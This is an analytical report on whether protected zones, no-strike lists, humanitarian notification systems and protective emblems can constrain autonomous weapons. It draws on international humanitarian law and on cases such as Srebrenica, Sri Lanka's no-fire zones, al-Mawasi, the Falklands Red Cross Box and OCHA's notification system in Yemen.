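# Whether protected zones, no-strike lists and protective emblems can bind autonomous weapons

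## What is protected in war, and what it means to bind a weapon

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians and, with narrow exceptions, on places such as hospitals, relief warehouses and museums. Armed forces learn where these places are in several ways. Warring parties agree on protected zones, or one authority declares them. Militaries keep no-strike lists, which are databases of places they may not attack. Through humanitarian notification, aid and medical organisations send the warring parties the coordinates of their buildings and the movements of their convoys. Hospitals display a protective emblem, a sign defined by treaty, such as the red cross or red crescent. Each of these works through a person who checks the map or list, or sees the emblem, and then holds fire.

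An autonomous weapon selects and attacks individual targets without that person. Can the same arrangements restrain it, and could anyone outside the military that owns it check that they do?

One such weapon, the Israeli Harpy, is already in service. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving on a target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

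Suppose the area contains a hospital. The hospital emits no radar signal of that kind, so the drone will not select it. But if an air-defence crew parks its radar vehicle against the hospital wall, the signal matches and the drone dives. The patients' presence makes no difference unless someone has supplied the hospital's position and a rule for using it. Weapons with more general sensors could also mistake a protected object for a target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb that Sari also discusses, compares images from its camera with learned features of target types, and an ambulance might share some of those features with a military truck.

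### What an attacker owes

Three duties govern every attack, and the main treaty text for them is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role under those conventions, applies these duties to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. A tank meets this test by its nature almost anywhere, but a bus meets it only while it serves the military. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*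 (2026) gives the example of a bus that had carried soldiers but became a civilian object again when it returned to civilian use before the strike. If there is doubt about whether a place that normally serves civilians still does, the attacker must presume that it does.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The radar at the hospital wall is a military objective, but an attacker must still weigh the expected harm to the patients and foreseeable later harm, such as the loss of the district's only operating theatre. There is no formula for what is excessive. The judgement depends on where and when the strike happens, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know at launch.

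Precautions put the other two duties into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A list of hospitals that a technician loads before launch is an instruction issued in advance. In the ICRC's view, such instructions are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack.

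Medical units, relief operations, cultural property and some other objects have special protection, beyond that of ordinary civilian objects. An ordinary civilian building, such as a bakery, loses its protection once it meets the test for a military objective, but a medical facility loses it only if someone uses the facility, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply, as the London policy institute Chatham House explains.

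### Protection comes before the notice

These protections do not depend on anyone having announced the site. Chatham House points out that the law of war does not mention humanitarian notification. Aid organisations have no obligation to notify, and a hospital that nobody has notified keeps its full protection. Under the preamble of Additional Protocol III of 2005, the duty to respect protected people and objects also follows from their legal status and does not depend on the use of an emblem. A no-strike list is a military's own record, so leaving a site off it does not change the site's legal protection. Protected zones are a partial exception, since some kinds rest on an agreement that adds to the general rules.

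Belligerents have got this wrong, or pretended to. In 2022 the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen. Coalition officials tried to justify the strike by saying that nobody had notified them of the building through the ICRC or OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The lack of notification gave them no legal justification.

A notice also does not prove that a place is still civilian. An armed group may have taken over a warehouse since an aid organisation sent in its coordinates. The organisation does not guarantee that this has not happened, so the attacker has to check.

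A programmer could easily write a rule that lets an autonomous weapon strike anything that looks like a target unless it is on a no-strike list. That rule would repeat the coalition's mistake of treating the list as the source of protection. The law requires the attacker to have grounds for treating an object as a military objective, and absence from a list is not such a ground. A no-strike list can therefore only remove places from a set of targets that the attacker has already justified on other grounds.

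### Weapons that select and tools that recommend

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision on each attack. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, and the ICRC uses nearly the same one. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, in a rudimentary way, as do the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Except for mines, militaries generally use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. A list of hospitals would make little difference to a weapon that shoots down missiles at sea, but the ICRC sees the range of targets and settings widening.

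Semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support tools fall outside the definition. Under the US definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a human operator has selected. They include some guided missiles that need no steering after launch. Decision-support tools recommend targets to people but do not fire weapons.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the specific target, under a working characterization reached in September 2026 by the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss rules for autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained to delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Attackers have determined the targets if they identify a particular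 enemy formation and send the weapon against it, but not if they name a category and leave the system to find members of it. The group adopted its report by consensus, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the full conference of states could not agree that November to negotiate a binding treaty.

If a system recommends striking a hospital, an officer can check the no-strike list before approving the strike, though a hurried officer may not. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that check between the sensor reading and the explosion. For the hospital to be protected, the weapon must already contain information identifying it, or the commander must have kept the weapon away from the area.

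The weapon contains a target profile, which is the stored description of sensor readings that it treats as a target. Richard Moyes gave the fullest early account of the idea in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. He wrote that a commander using a gun or an ordinary bomb applies force to a "where and when", while a commander using a sensor-triggered weapon applies it to a "what", and the place and time depend on what the sensors detect. His simplest example is a mine. An anti-personnel mine might go off under any weight above 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. Many things other than soldiers and tanks weigh that much, and all of them fall within the profile. A weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines has the same defect on a road that civilians share with troops.

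Designers can narrow a weapon's target profile, but the weapon then misses some of its real targets. Narrowing also doesn't solve the deeper problem that a hospital often differs from a barracks in its use but hardly at all in its shape. Zones, lists and notifications avoid this problem by giving a location. In Moyes's terms, they would add a "where not" to a weapon that selects by "what". The weapon would then need a reliable estimate of its own position and its target's, which the profile alone may not require.

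### Three meanings of "bind"

The ICRC and Sari agree that the law binds the people who use the weapon and that the machine itself has no legal duties. They disagree about when people must carry out their duties. For the ICRC, an attack begins at activation, the last moment at which a human can judge it. The user must therefore be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation, would be lawful. Sari replies that verifying a target has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one so classified. The last part cannot happen until the weapon has found something. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but the object the weapon detects may be an ice-cream van. The machine must therefore do some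 of the checking on behalf of people, who remain responsible for it.

Sari is right about the ice-cream van, but a fixed hospital is an easier case, because a commander can learn its position before launch and on either view has to take account of it. For judgements that arise only after launch, Sari gives the user three options. The system can hand control back to a human, make the judgement itself, or break off the attack whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle. He considers breaking off the least technically demanding option, but one that reduces the weapon's military usefulness. A rule that stops the weapon from striking near a hospital is a simple way of doing this. The ICRC cautions that a technical feature does not by itself discharge the duty to take precautions, and that applies to such a rule too.

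Software binds the machine through a hard constraint, a rule that blocks an attack even if the weapon's target-selection software recommends it. This is attractive because the constraint can work even when target selection has gone wrong. But it matches the law only as closely as its data do. It will permit a strike on a clinic that is missing from the no-strike list, and it will block a strike on a building that has lost its protection but is still listed. Whoever installed the constraint can usually remove it.

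An agreement between belligerents binds in another way. A treaty legally obliges the states that join it, whether or not anyone is watching. But in the middle of a war, a promise about weapons restrains a party only so far as others can tell whether it is keeping the promise, since a side that suspects cheating has less reason to hold back itself. The ICRC attributes the survival of anti-personnel mines partly to military powers' reluctance to give them up before their potential adversaries do. Inspectors can at least count mines, whereas a drone with a hard constraint looks identical from outside to one of the same model without it, and states are protective of the technology inside. The same United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding, given as the CCW group was finishing its report, that the text requires no sharing of proprietary technology, source code or training data.

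### The chain that has to hold

A hospital may escape a strike by luck, or because it resembles nothing in the target profile. For a zone, list, notice or emblem to be what saves it, five things must all be true:

1. The party using the weapon is willing to spare the site.
2. Someone has identified the site and its location.
3. That information reaches the weapon and is still current.
4. The weapon can apply it under the conditions of the attack.
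5. Nobody removes or disables the constraint before the strike.

Notification has already shown weaknesses at the start of this chain. Chatham House reports that some medical organisations in Syria stayed out of the notification system because they feared that belligerents would use the coordinates to attack hospitals, so the system lacked their locations. Transmission was also uncertain, because the Syrian government never took part and OCHA assumed that Russia, which did, was passing the information on. Elsewhere, some governments have refused aid organisations direct contact with their armed forces, so notices have gone through diplomats.

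Protection can also fail at the last step in the chain, the weapon itself. Bad weather or false satellite-navigation signals can cause a weapon to miscalculate its position, even when its data on protected sites are correct. An enemy may tamper with the software, or the weapon's own side may switch the constraint off, sometimes for a lawful reason.

If each of the five conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59 times in a hundred. In practice the conditions are not independent. Willingness matters most, because a party that wants to hit hospitals can spoil every later step, and automation cannot make that party willing to spare them. Automation may well help with transferring and using information, since software can be made to check a list every time, but it also removes the pilot who might have recognised an unlisted hospital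 by the ambulances outside. Each later step, from agreeing a zone to inspecting the finished weapon, has to be judged by which of the five conditions it makes more likely to hold and which it does not improve.

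## Agreeing a protected zone and keeping it

Whether a protected zone holds has depended mostly on what each side gives up by leaving it alone, and the treaty rules try to keep that loss small. Zones look like the easiest of the arrangements to build into an autonomous weapon, which can stay out by comparing positions with a boundary. But pilots and gunners could always do the same with a map, and zones have still failed badly.

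### The zones in the treaties

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 provides for hospital zones for wounded and sick soldiers. Article 14 of the Fourth Convention extends the idea to civilians and adds safety zones for the elderly, children under fifteen, expectant mothers and mothers of children under seven. Chatham House sees no reason to exclude other civilians. It adds that a hospital zone must admit wounded enemy soldiers.

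A state may set up these zones on its own territory, even in peacetime, but it needs an agreement with the enemy to have them recognised. The conventions include a draft agreement for this purpose, as *Protected Areas and Zones* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains. The conditions favour places where nobody will want to fight. In the ICRC's list, the zones must lie outside areas likely to become important for the war, their roads must carry no soldiers or military supplies, even in transit, and nobody may defend them by military means. The draft agreement also allows inspection. If inspectors find a violation, the side running the zone has five days to correct it, after which the other side may renounce the agreement.

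Article 15 of *Geneva Convention (IV)*, as reproduced by Infoplease, provides for neutralised zones in regions where fighting is under way. Any party may propose one to the enemy, directly or through a neutral state or humanitarian organisation. The zone shelters the wounded, whether soldiers or civilians, and civilians who stay out of the fighting and do no military work while they live there. The parties must sign a written agreement on the zone's location, administration, food supply, supervision, start date and duration.

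Additional Protocol I adds two kinds of protected zone. Under Article 59, the side that holds a town near the front may declare it a non-defended locality. That side must withdraw its combatants and mobile weapons, stop all hostile acts and leave the town open for the enemy to occupy. The declaration does not need the enemy's consent. If the town meets the conditions, attacking it is illegal, and an enemy who thinks it does not meet them must say so immediately. This spares the inhabitants a bombardment but lets the enemy in, so it is worth doing only if the enemy will treat them decently.

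Under Article 60, a demilitarised zone requires an agreement, which can be oral. Combatants and mobile weapons must leave, and neither side may extend its operations into the zone in breach of the terms. The parties can also agree in advance that, if the fighting comes close, neither will use the zone for military purposes or revoke its status. A serious breach by one side releases the other from the agreement, but civilians inside the zone keep their ordinary protections.

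Anyone setting up a protected zone has to settle who consents to it, how completely fighters and weapons must leave, where its boundary runs, who checks compliance, and when it ends. An autonomous weapon could store the boundary and end date as data. People still have to obtain consent, remove fighters and inspect the zone on the ground, and most problems with protected zones have come from these tasks.

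### Zones without the other side's consent

The United Nations Security Council can designate an area by resolution and demand that everyone respect it, as it did with the "safe areas" in Bosnia in 1993. A resolution can legally bind states whether or not the fighters agree to it, but if the fighters ignore it, somebody has to keep them out by force.

An attacking army can also declare a zone by itself and tell civilians to go there, as Sri Lanka's did in 2009 and Israel's did in Gaza from 2023. A non-defended locality under Article 59 is also declared by one side, but that side is the defender, which gives up its defence in return. An attacker that declares a zone promises only its own restraint and can redraw the area whenever it likes, while the fighters on the other side have promised nothing. Civilians who stay outside such a zone do not lose any protection.

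### Srebrenica

By April 1993, Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia crowded with Bosnian Muslims, or Bosniacs. On 16 April the Security Council demanded that all parties treat the town as a safe area, and in May it added Sarajevo, Tuzla, Žepa, Goražde and Bihać. *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) is the United Nations' official account of what followed. Its author, Secretary-General Kofi Annan, had headed UN peacekeeping for much of the period, and he criticises his former department harshly.

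Officials had seen the problems months before the Council acted. The parties might not consent, no part of Bosnia was free of soldiers, and the peacekeepers would need many more troops. Calling some towns safe also implied that the others were not. The peacekeeping force's commander estimated that deterring attacks on the six areas through strength would take about 34,000 additional troops. The Council authorised 7,600 and relied on the threat of air strikes to make up the difference. Nearly seven months later, fewer than 3,000 of those troops had arrived.

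Those figures cover all six areas, and the lighter plan assigned no extra troops to Srebrenica. The whole UN force in Bosnia later grew to more than 30,000, yet Srebrenica never had more than two or three companies of infantry. So the problem was a lack of will as well as a lack of troops, since at first none of the governments that sponsored the main resolution offered soldiers to carry it out.

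The Council's resolutions established the safe areas without the parties' consent, as Annan concludes, but Srebrenica also had a signed agreement. Two days after the first resolution, the Bosniac and Serb commanders agreed to demilitarise the town. On 8 May they signed a fuller agreement that covered the whole enclave and described it as a demilitarised zone under Article 60. Because the Serbs had the heavy weapons, the terms required the Bosniacs to disarm first. The Serbs would then pull back the tanks and guns that threatened the enclave. The Bosniacs handed over about 300 weapons, many of them useless, and kept others. The Serbs never withdrew their heavy weapons. Annan judged that partial disarmament only made the enclave an easier target.

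In April 1993, a Canadian peacekeeping officer warned visiting ambassadors that the Security Council's authority "is of no importance to the Serbs in the area."

The boundary was also disputed, because the April agreement did not define the area to be demilitarised. The Bosniac commander thought it meant the built-up town, and the Serbs disagreed. The parties agreed a map in May, but the peacekeepers apparently mislaid it and the dispute continued. At Goražde nobody had drawn a clear boundary. When Serb forces advanced there in 1994, the UN commander in Bosnia thought that an attack on government troops defending the line around a safe area was not an attack on the safe area. The Serbs ended up holding about 15 per cent of what people had presumed to be the safe area.

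The Dutch battalion that took over in January 1995 had about 600 soldiers in the enclave, roughly half of them infantry. From late April the Serbs let none of its members in or out, so about 150 soldiers on leave could not return. The battalion watched a perimeter of some 50 kilometres from eight main observation posts with about seven soldiers each, which left large blind spots. The Serbs attacked on 6 July with tanks, artillery and infantry. Annan describes 150 lightly armed Dutch fighting men facing 2,000 Serbs. The Dutch commander asked repeatedly for air support, but his superiors discouraged the early requests, and some later ones may never have reached the top of the chain of command. The town fell on 11 July. Serb soldiers then killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men, according to a later estimate in the Macau Daily Times.

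Serb commanders had complained of raids from inside the enclave. In the biggest, raiders killed up to four people in a nearby village and took about a hundred sheep. Annan found no credible evidence that the raids provoked the offensive. The Serb leadership wanted the land without its inhabitants, so the attack was meant to remove or kill the civilians.

Srebrenica is a poor case for any technical remedy. Even if the Serb army had owned armed drones and software had stopped every one of them at the zone's boundary, its tanks and infantry would still have taken the town. Most of the killing came after the town fell, when Serb soldiers executed prisoners.

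A threat of force can substitute for an attacker's consent for as long as the attacker believes it. One arrangement in Bosnia worked this way for a while. After a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market in February 1994, NATO gave both sides ten days to move their heavy weapons 20 kilometres from the city centre or put them under UN control, and threatened air strikes on any that remained. Many of the weapons were removed, firing fell substantially, and life in the city was closer to normal for several months before conditions worsened again.

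In 1993 the peacekeepers' commander wanted the criteria for air strikes kept vague, because belligerents who knew the threshold would attack just below it. Enemies could exploit a boundary in a weapon's software in the same way. If they learn where the boundary is and that the weapon will not cross it, they can set up a gun a few metres inside the protected zone.

### Sri Lanka and al-Mawasi

In early 2009, as the Sri Lankan army closed in on the last territory held by the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force it had fought for decades, the government declared three successive no-fire zones and encouraged civilians to gather in them. In 2011, a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General found that the government had shelled all three on a large scale, even after indicating that it would stop using heavy weapons. In the passage printed in HuffPost's *UN*, the panel attributed most civilian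 casualties in the final phases of the war to government shelling and said the government knew the effects of the shelling from its own intelligence and from notices by the United Nations, the ICRC and others.

The panel published 16 satellite images with its findings. According to Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka* (2011), they show repeated artillery hits on hospitals and government batteries constantly redirected to target the three zones. Sri Lanka's president and defence secretary denied that their forces had caused civilian casualties. The images are hard to explain by stray shells and fit better with gunners aiming into the zones, whether at Tiger fighters or at civilians. The panel also found credible allegations that the Tigers had fired from among civilians and stopped them from leaving.

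The number of dead is much less certain. *UN report faults Sri Lanka, Tamil Tigers over war conduct*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that an internal UN report put civilian deaths at 7,000 in April 2009, before the final assault. The panel cited "credible sources" for an estimate of as many as 40,000. Neither figure is limited to deaths inside the zones.

If the shells had been autonomous weapons with the zones loaded as hard constraints, they would have spared a great many people. But the government that chose the zones also commanded the guns, and could have saved the same people by ordering its gunners to stop. A constraint would have made a difference only if the government could neither switch it off nor use other weapons.

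Al-Mawasi, a strip of Gaza's southern coast, raises the same problem, but its boundary kept changing. Israel designated it a humanitarian zone in October 2023, told Palestinians to go there, and later extended it into the cities of Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah. More than a million people were living there, many in tents. BBC Verify counted 97 Israeli strikes inside the zone between May 2024 and January 2025. The strikes killed 550 Palestinians, according to Arab News' *Israel struck Gaza ‘humanitarian zone’ almost 100 times, BBC analysis finds*.

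The count could be wrong in either direction. The Israeli journalist Yonah Jeremy Bob points out in *Will the IDF counter the BBC's analysis on strikes in humanitarian zones?* that it uses data from Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry and local reporting. But the BBC left out strikes in parts of the zone where the army had issued evacuation notices, according to the Saudi Gazette, so the full number was probably higher.

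Those notices also made the boundary unclear. If they count as changes, the line moved 20 times, and the zone's area varied from about 7 to 72 square kilometres. The Israeli military replied that a notice does not shrink the zone, because residents return once the danger has passed. But the BBC found only two occasions when the military had explicitly told residents on social media that they could go back. Even a family with a phone had trouble knowing whether it was inside the zone on a given day, and a weapon loaded with the previous week's boundary could not have determined this reliably either.

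An out-of-date map cannot explain all the strikes. The Israeli military said Hamas fighters were operating in the zone, and it deliberately struck people there. One strike on al-Mawasi killed at least 12 people, including women and children. The Week's *Has Gaza's 'safe zone' fallen apart?* names the intended targets as Hamas's police chief, Mahmoud Salah, and his deputy. In April 2025 Airwars' *Israel and Gaza 2023*, a record of reported civilian harm, logged another strike on displaced people's tents in the area.

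Israel and Hamas had never agreed that Hamas would keep its fighters out of the zone and Israel would not attack it. The Israeli military therefore treated targets inside the zone as open to attack, subject to the usual rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A boundary set in the weapon would have blocked such strikes, so a commander who wanted to make them would have removed it.

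### Zones that held

In the Falklands war of 1982, Argentina and Britain kept a neutral zone at sea called the Red Cross Box. Britain suggested it, and the two sides set it up without a special written agreement, according to the ICRC's *Argentina/United Kingdom, The Red Cross Box*. It lay on the high seas north of the islands and was about twenty nautical miles across. Four British and three Argentine hospital ships operated there, by the USNI Blog's count, while infantry fought at Goose Green some sixty miles to the south. The ships waited in the Box for casualties and exchanged wounded.

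If the Box was roughly a circle, it covered more than 1,000 square kilometres, many times the area of al-Mawasi at its largest. It held only a handful of ships and had no population for fighters to hide in. Neither side wanted that stretch of water, and leaving it alone did not hamper either fleet. Each side also had wounded men to recover, so attacking the other's hospital ships would have put its own at risk.

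Communication also helped. The Argentine ships used radio stations on their own coast, and the British ones used a satellite link, the first time anyone had done so for medical transport. The law forbade hospital ships to use secret codes, which reassured the enemy but meant that a warship could not tell a hospital ship that casualties were coming without risking revealing its own position. The arrangement worked well enough that lawyers copied it in paragraph 160 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which says that parties may agree on such zones. The manual's commentary credits the Box as the inspiration.

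In the same war, the two sides also agreed in writing to a neutral zone on land, in the islands' capital, Stanley, with ICRC delegates as go-betweens. The ICRC's *Falklands/Malvinas* calls this a rare occurrence in the history of humanitarian law. The war ended soon afterwards, so the zone was barely tested.

The ICRC had earlier set up neutralised zones in two cities under attack. In December 1971, as Indian forces approached Dhaka, it set up zones there, including one at the Intercontinental Hotel. The governor of East Pakistan resigned before taking refuge in the hotel, which fits the rule that people in a neutralised zone may do no work of a military character. The Pakistani garrison surrendered two days later. In 1974 the ICRC arranged zones in Nicosia during the Turkish invasion of Cyprus, when the fighting came in two short bursts.

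Dhaka, Nicosia and the Box were all small or remote zones that did not stand in the way of anything the attacker badly wanted. Regular armies under central command surrounded them, and the ICRC was present or acting as a channel between the sides. They also needed to last only days or weeks, whereas Srebrenica had to survive more than two years of siege. These cases are good evidence that a zone can work when the attacker gives up little by sparing it, but much weaker evidence that one can protect a city that one side is determined to take.

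A boundary programmed into a weapon could prevent accidents, but only where both sides already want to respect the zone. In May 1982 an Argentine Exocet, a missile that homes on ships by radar, hit the British container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, apparently after decoys had drawn it away from warships. A missile diverted in this way near hospital ships could hit one of them, whatever the intentions of the crew that fired it. Software given the limits of the Box could have ruled out a target inside it.

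### What a weapon that obeyed the boundary would have changed

The causes of failure overlapped, and nearly all of them were present at Srebrenica. The table covers each cause separately, on the assumption that the attacker's autonomous weapons were programmed with the zone's boundary and worked as designed.

| Cause of failure | Where it appeared | Would a weapon that obeyed the boundary have changed the outcome? |
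|---|---|---|
| No consent, or consent that one side did not honour | The Bosnian safe areas; Srebrenica's demilitarisation agreements | Very little. A party that rejects the zone has no reason to load the boundary or to leave it switched on. |
| Fighters inside | Sri Lanka; al-Mawasi, according to the Israeli military | Yes, for as long as the constraint stayed on. It would also have sheltered the fighters, which gives the attacker a strong motive to remove it. |
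| No force to defend the zone | Srebrenica | No. Ground troops took the town, and no restriction on one side's drones would have stopped them. |
| Unclear or shifting boundary | Goražde; Srebrenica's lost map; al-Mawasi | Only if the parties had first settled the line and kept the weapon's copy current. Otherwise the weapon would have obeyed the wrong line. |
| Deliberate attack | Srebrenica; the shelling of Sri Lanka's no-fire zones; strikes on chosen people in al-Mawasi | Only if the attacker could neither lift the constraint nor switch to other weapons. In all three cases the attacker had other weapons. |

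## Compiling and sharing a list of protected sites

Most clinics and aid warehouses lie outside any agreed zone, so aid organisations try to protect them by telling belligerents where they are. Chatham House notes that the UN can arrange this with one side alone, without any agreement between the enemies. If the process works, each notice becomes an entry in a military's no-strike list, which software can check fairly easily. But today's lists were compiled for human readers, and the entries often lack details that an autonomous weapon would need.

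### A clinic and a convoy in Yemen

The notification system with the widest scope so far is in Yemen, where OCHA set it up in April 2015, a month after a Saudi-led coalition intervened in the war. Under OCHA's standard procedure, *Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* (2021), aid organisations send OCHA details of their sites and journeys, and OCHA forwards them to a coalition office called the Evacuation and Humanitarian Operations Committee (EHOC).

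Suppose an aid organisation runs a clinic in Ibb, Yemen. Because the clinic is a fixed site, the organisation asks OCHA to add it to the list of permanently notified sites. OCHA's *The Humanitarian Notification System* requires the organisation to supply accurate GPS coordinates, the clinic's name in English and Arabic, its location and purpose, and the name of a contact person. The organisation must check these details itself. An earlier version of the rules, OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines*, required the organisation's security officer and head of mission to verify the entry first. OCHA's staff send back incomplete forms, but they do not check that the building is a clinic or that it stands at those coordinates.

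OCHA then holds the entry for the next batch. The training slides in OCHA's *Humanitarian Notification System* (2023) describe a two-week cycle. On the second Wednesday, staff merge the new sites into a spreadsheet and make a matching map file. On Thursday they send both to EHOC with a diplomatic note, and the new list usually takes effect 48 hours later. A clinic that just misses one batch therefore waits a little over two weeks. Under the earlier rules, OCHA sent the list weekly.

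The trucks need a separate notice, in which the organisation submits the route, the coordinates of each stop with arrival and departure times, the cargo and its weight, and the names of everyone travelling, including the drivers. It also uploads photographs of the trucks' number plates and roof logos. An OCHA duty officer numbers the notice and emails it to EHOC, which usually takes 24 hours to process it. EHOC may acknowledge the notice, return it because of an error such as a wrong coordinate, or fail to answer.

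The rules require 48 hours' notice for a journey, or 24 in an emergency. The training slides add two hours to each period for OCHA's own work, and EHOC accepts ordinary notices only between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. For trucks to leave at 8 a.m. on 25 April, the organisation has to file by 2 p.m. on the 22nd, 66 hours ahead. EHOC will not acknowledge a journey at night. If fighting closes the road, the organisation must file a new form and allow time for EHOC to process it.

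Elsewhere the usual advice is to give 24 hours' notice. The Norwegian Refugee Council's guide *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)* explains that military planners need this time to include the journey in their target planning. A late entry for a clinic is still useful because the clinic has not moved, but a late notice for a convoy is useless once the trucks have passed. A convoy running an hour behind schedule may also be 40 kilometres from where the planners expect it. Longer notice gives a military more time to inform its units, but it also makes the plan more likely to change before the trucks leave.

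Some organisations, such as the ICRC and the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), bypass OCHA and deal with belligerents directly. MSF first negotiates its presence and asks for assurances of safety, and sends coordinates last.

### Into a military's database

In Yemen the coalition adds the permanent sites it accepts to a no-strike list, according to The Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes much more fully how a military builds such a list.

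If the Ibb clinic came to the US military's attention, somebody would nominate it for the no-strike list. Nominations can come from military units, other government agencies or allies, and commands should expect outsiders to send information by email, phone or fax. An analyst would then give the clinic an identification number and the category code for medical clinics, 43420. Clinics belong to Category I, the most sensitive, along with schools, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes private housing, markets and non-nuclear power stations.

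The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the checks. Its staff look for mistakes such as a coordinate that marks the city centre, one building with two names, or a wrong category code. If the clinic is at risk, the regional command may list it before anyone has verified it. The regional commander approves the list. Units read it from a central database, and allies without access receive it by email or other means. Units can also display the list as a layer on their battle-management screens. Before any attack, they must check the target against the latest version.

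Larry Lewis of CNA, a US research organisation, points out that static no-strike lists leave out humanitarian movements such as convoys, so a military needs another way to tell the people who approve strikes about them. *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, 2022) also recommends that each entry include the organisation's contact details, so that officers can ask about changes or give a warning before an attack.

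US commands must also compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes. This catches a building that appears on both lists, but not one that appears only on the target list. In 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary US inquiry found American forces likely responsible and blamed outdated DIA target coding, according to news reports summarised by Just Security. The US military had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI tools turned the error into an operational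 decision faster and with fewer chances to check it, though they did not necessarily create the error.

Each revalidation presumably made the Minab record look more current than it was. A useful entry would show both when someone last examined the site and when someone last approved the record.

Compiling and maintaining a no-strike list takes staff. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that cuts to civilian-protection work had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately in conflict zones (The Intercept, 2026). The military had also stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. That database is separate from the no-strike list, but the cuts make it harder to assume that anyone is maintaining the list well.

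### Choices in designing a notification system

Humanitarian notification systems have no common standard. Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, counted 13 of them in 11 conflicts since 2011, all run by the UN or the US aid agency USAID. The practitioners they consulted, most of them humanitarians, disagreed even about what the systems were for.

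*Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals*, by the Stanford lawyers Allen Weiner and Bailey Ulbricht in Articles of War, distinguishes two aims for a notification system, protection and accountability. To protect hospitals, its operators might withhold the list from a party that attacks them, or blur the coordinates. To support accountability, they would keep proof that each party had received the exact locations, so that an attacker could not easily call a strike a mistake. But belligerents might then refuse to take part, and aid organisations might fear for their neutrality. Blurred coordinates would be of little use to an autonomous weapon, which would have to avoid a whole neighbourhood to be sure of sparing one clinic.

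Lewis thinks the receiving party should have to acknowledge each entry, because silence leaves aid workers unsure whether anyone got the message. Chatham House objects that acknowledgement easily turns into permission. In some countries, UN security rules forbid staff to travel until the acknowledgement arrives, which lets a belligerent stop a convoy by not answering. NRC cites a 2022 evaluation of aid in Yemen, which found that a lack of proof of notification had often hampered access, even though the notification system was voluntary. An automatic receipt would avoid most of these problems, because no official would have to decide anything. But it would prove only that the message had reached a computer at headquarters, so a clinic's staff would still not know whether the drone unit had it.

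MSF gives its locations to every party in a conflict, including armed groups. OCHA has mostly notified states, because states were conducting the significant air operations. That reason weakens as armed groups acquire long-range drones. In Yemen, OCHA did not notify the Houthis, the armed movement fighting the coalition, partly because it feared they would abuse information about journeys. Excluding a party requires someone to judge its conduct, and an aid coordinator who does so may no longer seem neutral. The Articles of War essay suggests having an independent panel make that decision, or letting each organisation choose who receives its coordinates. The second option seems easier to set up during a war, but it would leave the parties with different lists.

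There is also a case for vetting sites before listing them. If OCHA had inspected the Ibb clinic, it could help refute a false claim that fighters were using it. But OCHA has no intelligence service, the inspection would soon be out of date, and the law makes the attacker responsible for checking. Chatham House would instead keep the list short by limiting it to humanitarian premises and places that aid organisations directly control. The Yemen list went far beyond this, growing to more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories. OCHA also sent temporary notices for restaurants and supermarkets that UN staff visited.

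Chatham House doubts that any belligerent can make meaningful use of 28,000 entries. Software weakens part of that objection, since a computer can compare a target with all of them almost instantly, but it does not help establish how many of the sites still serve the purpose for which they were listed.

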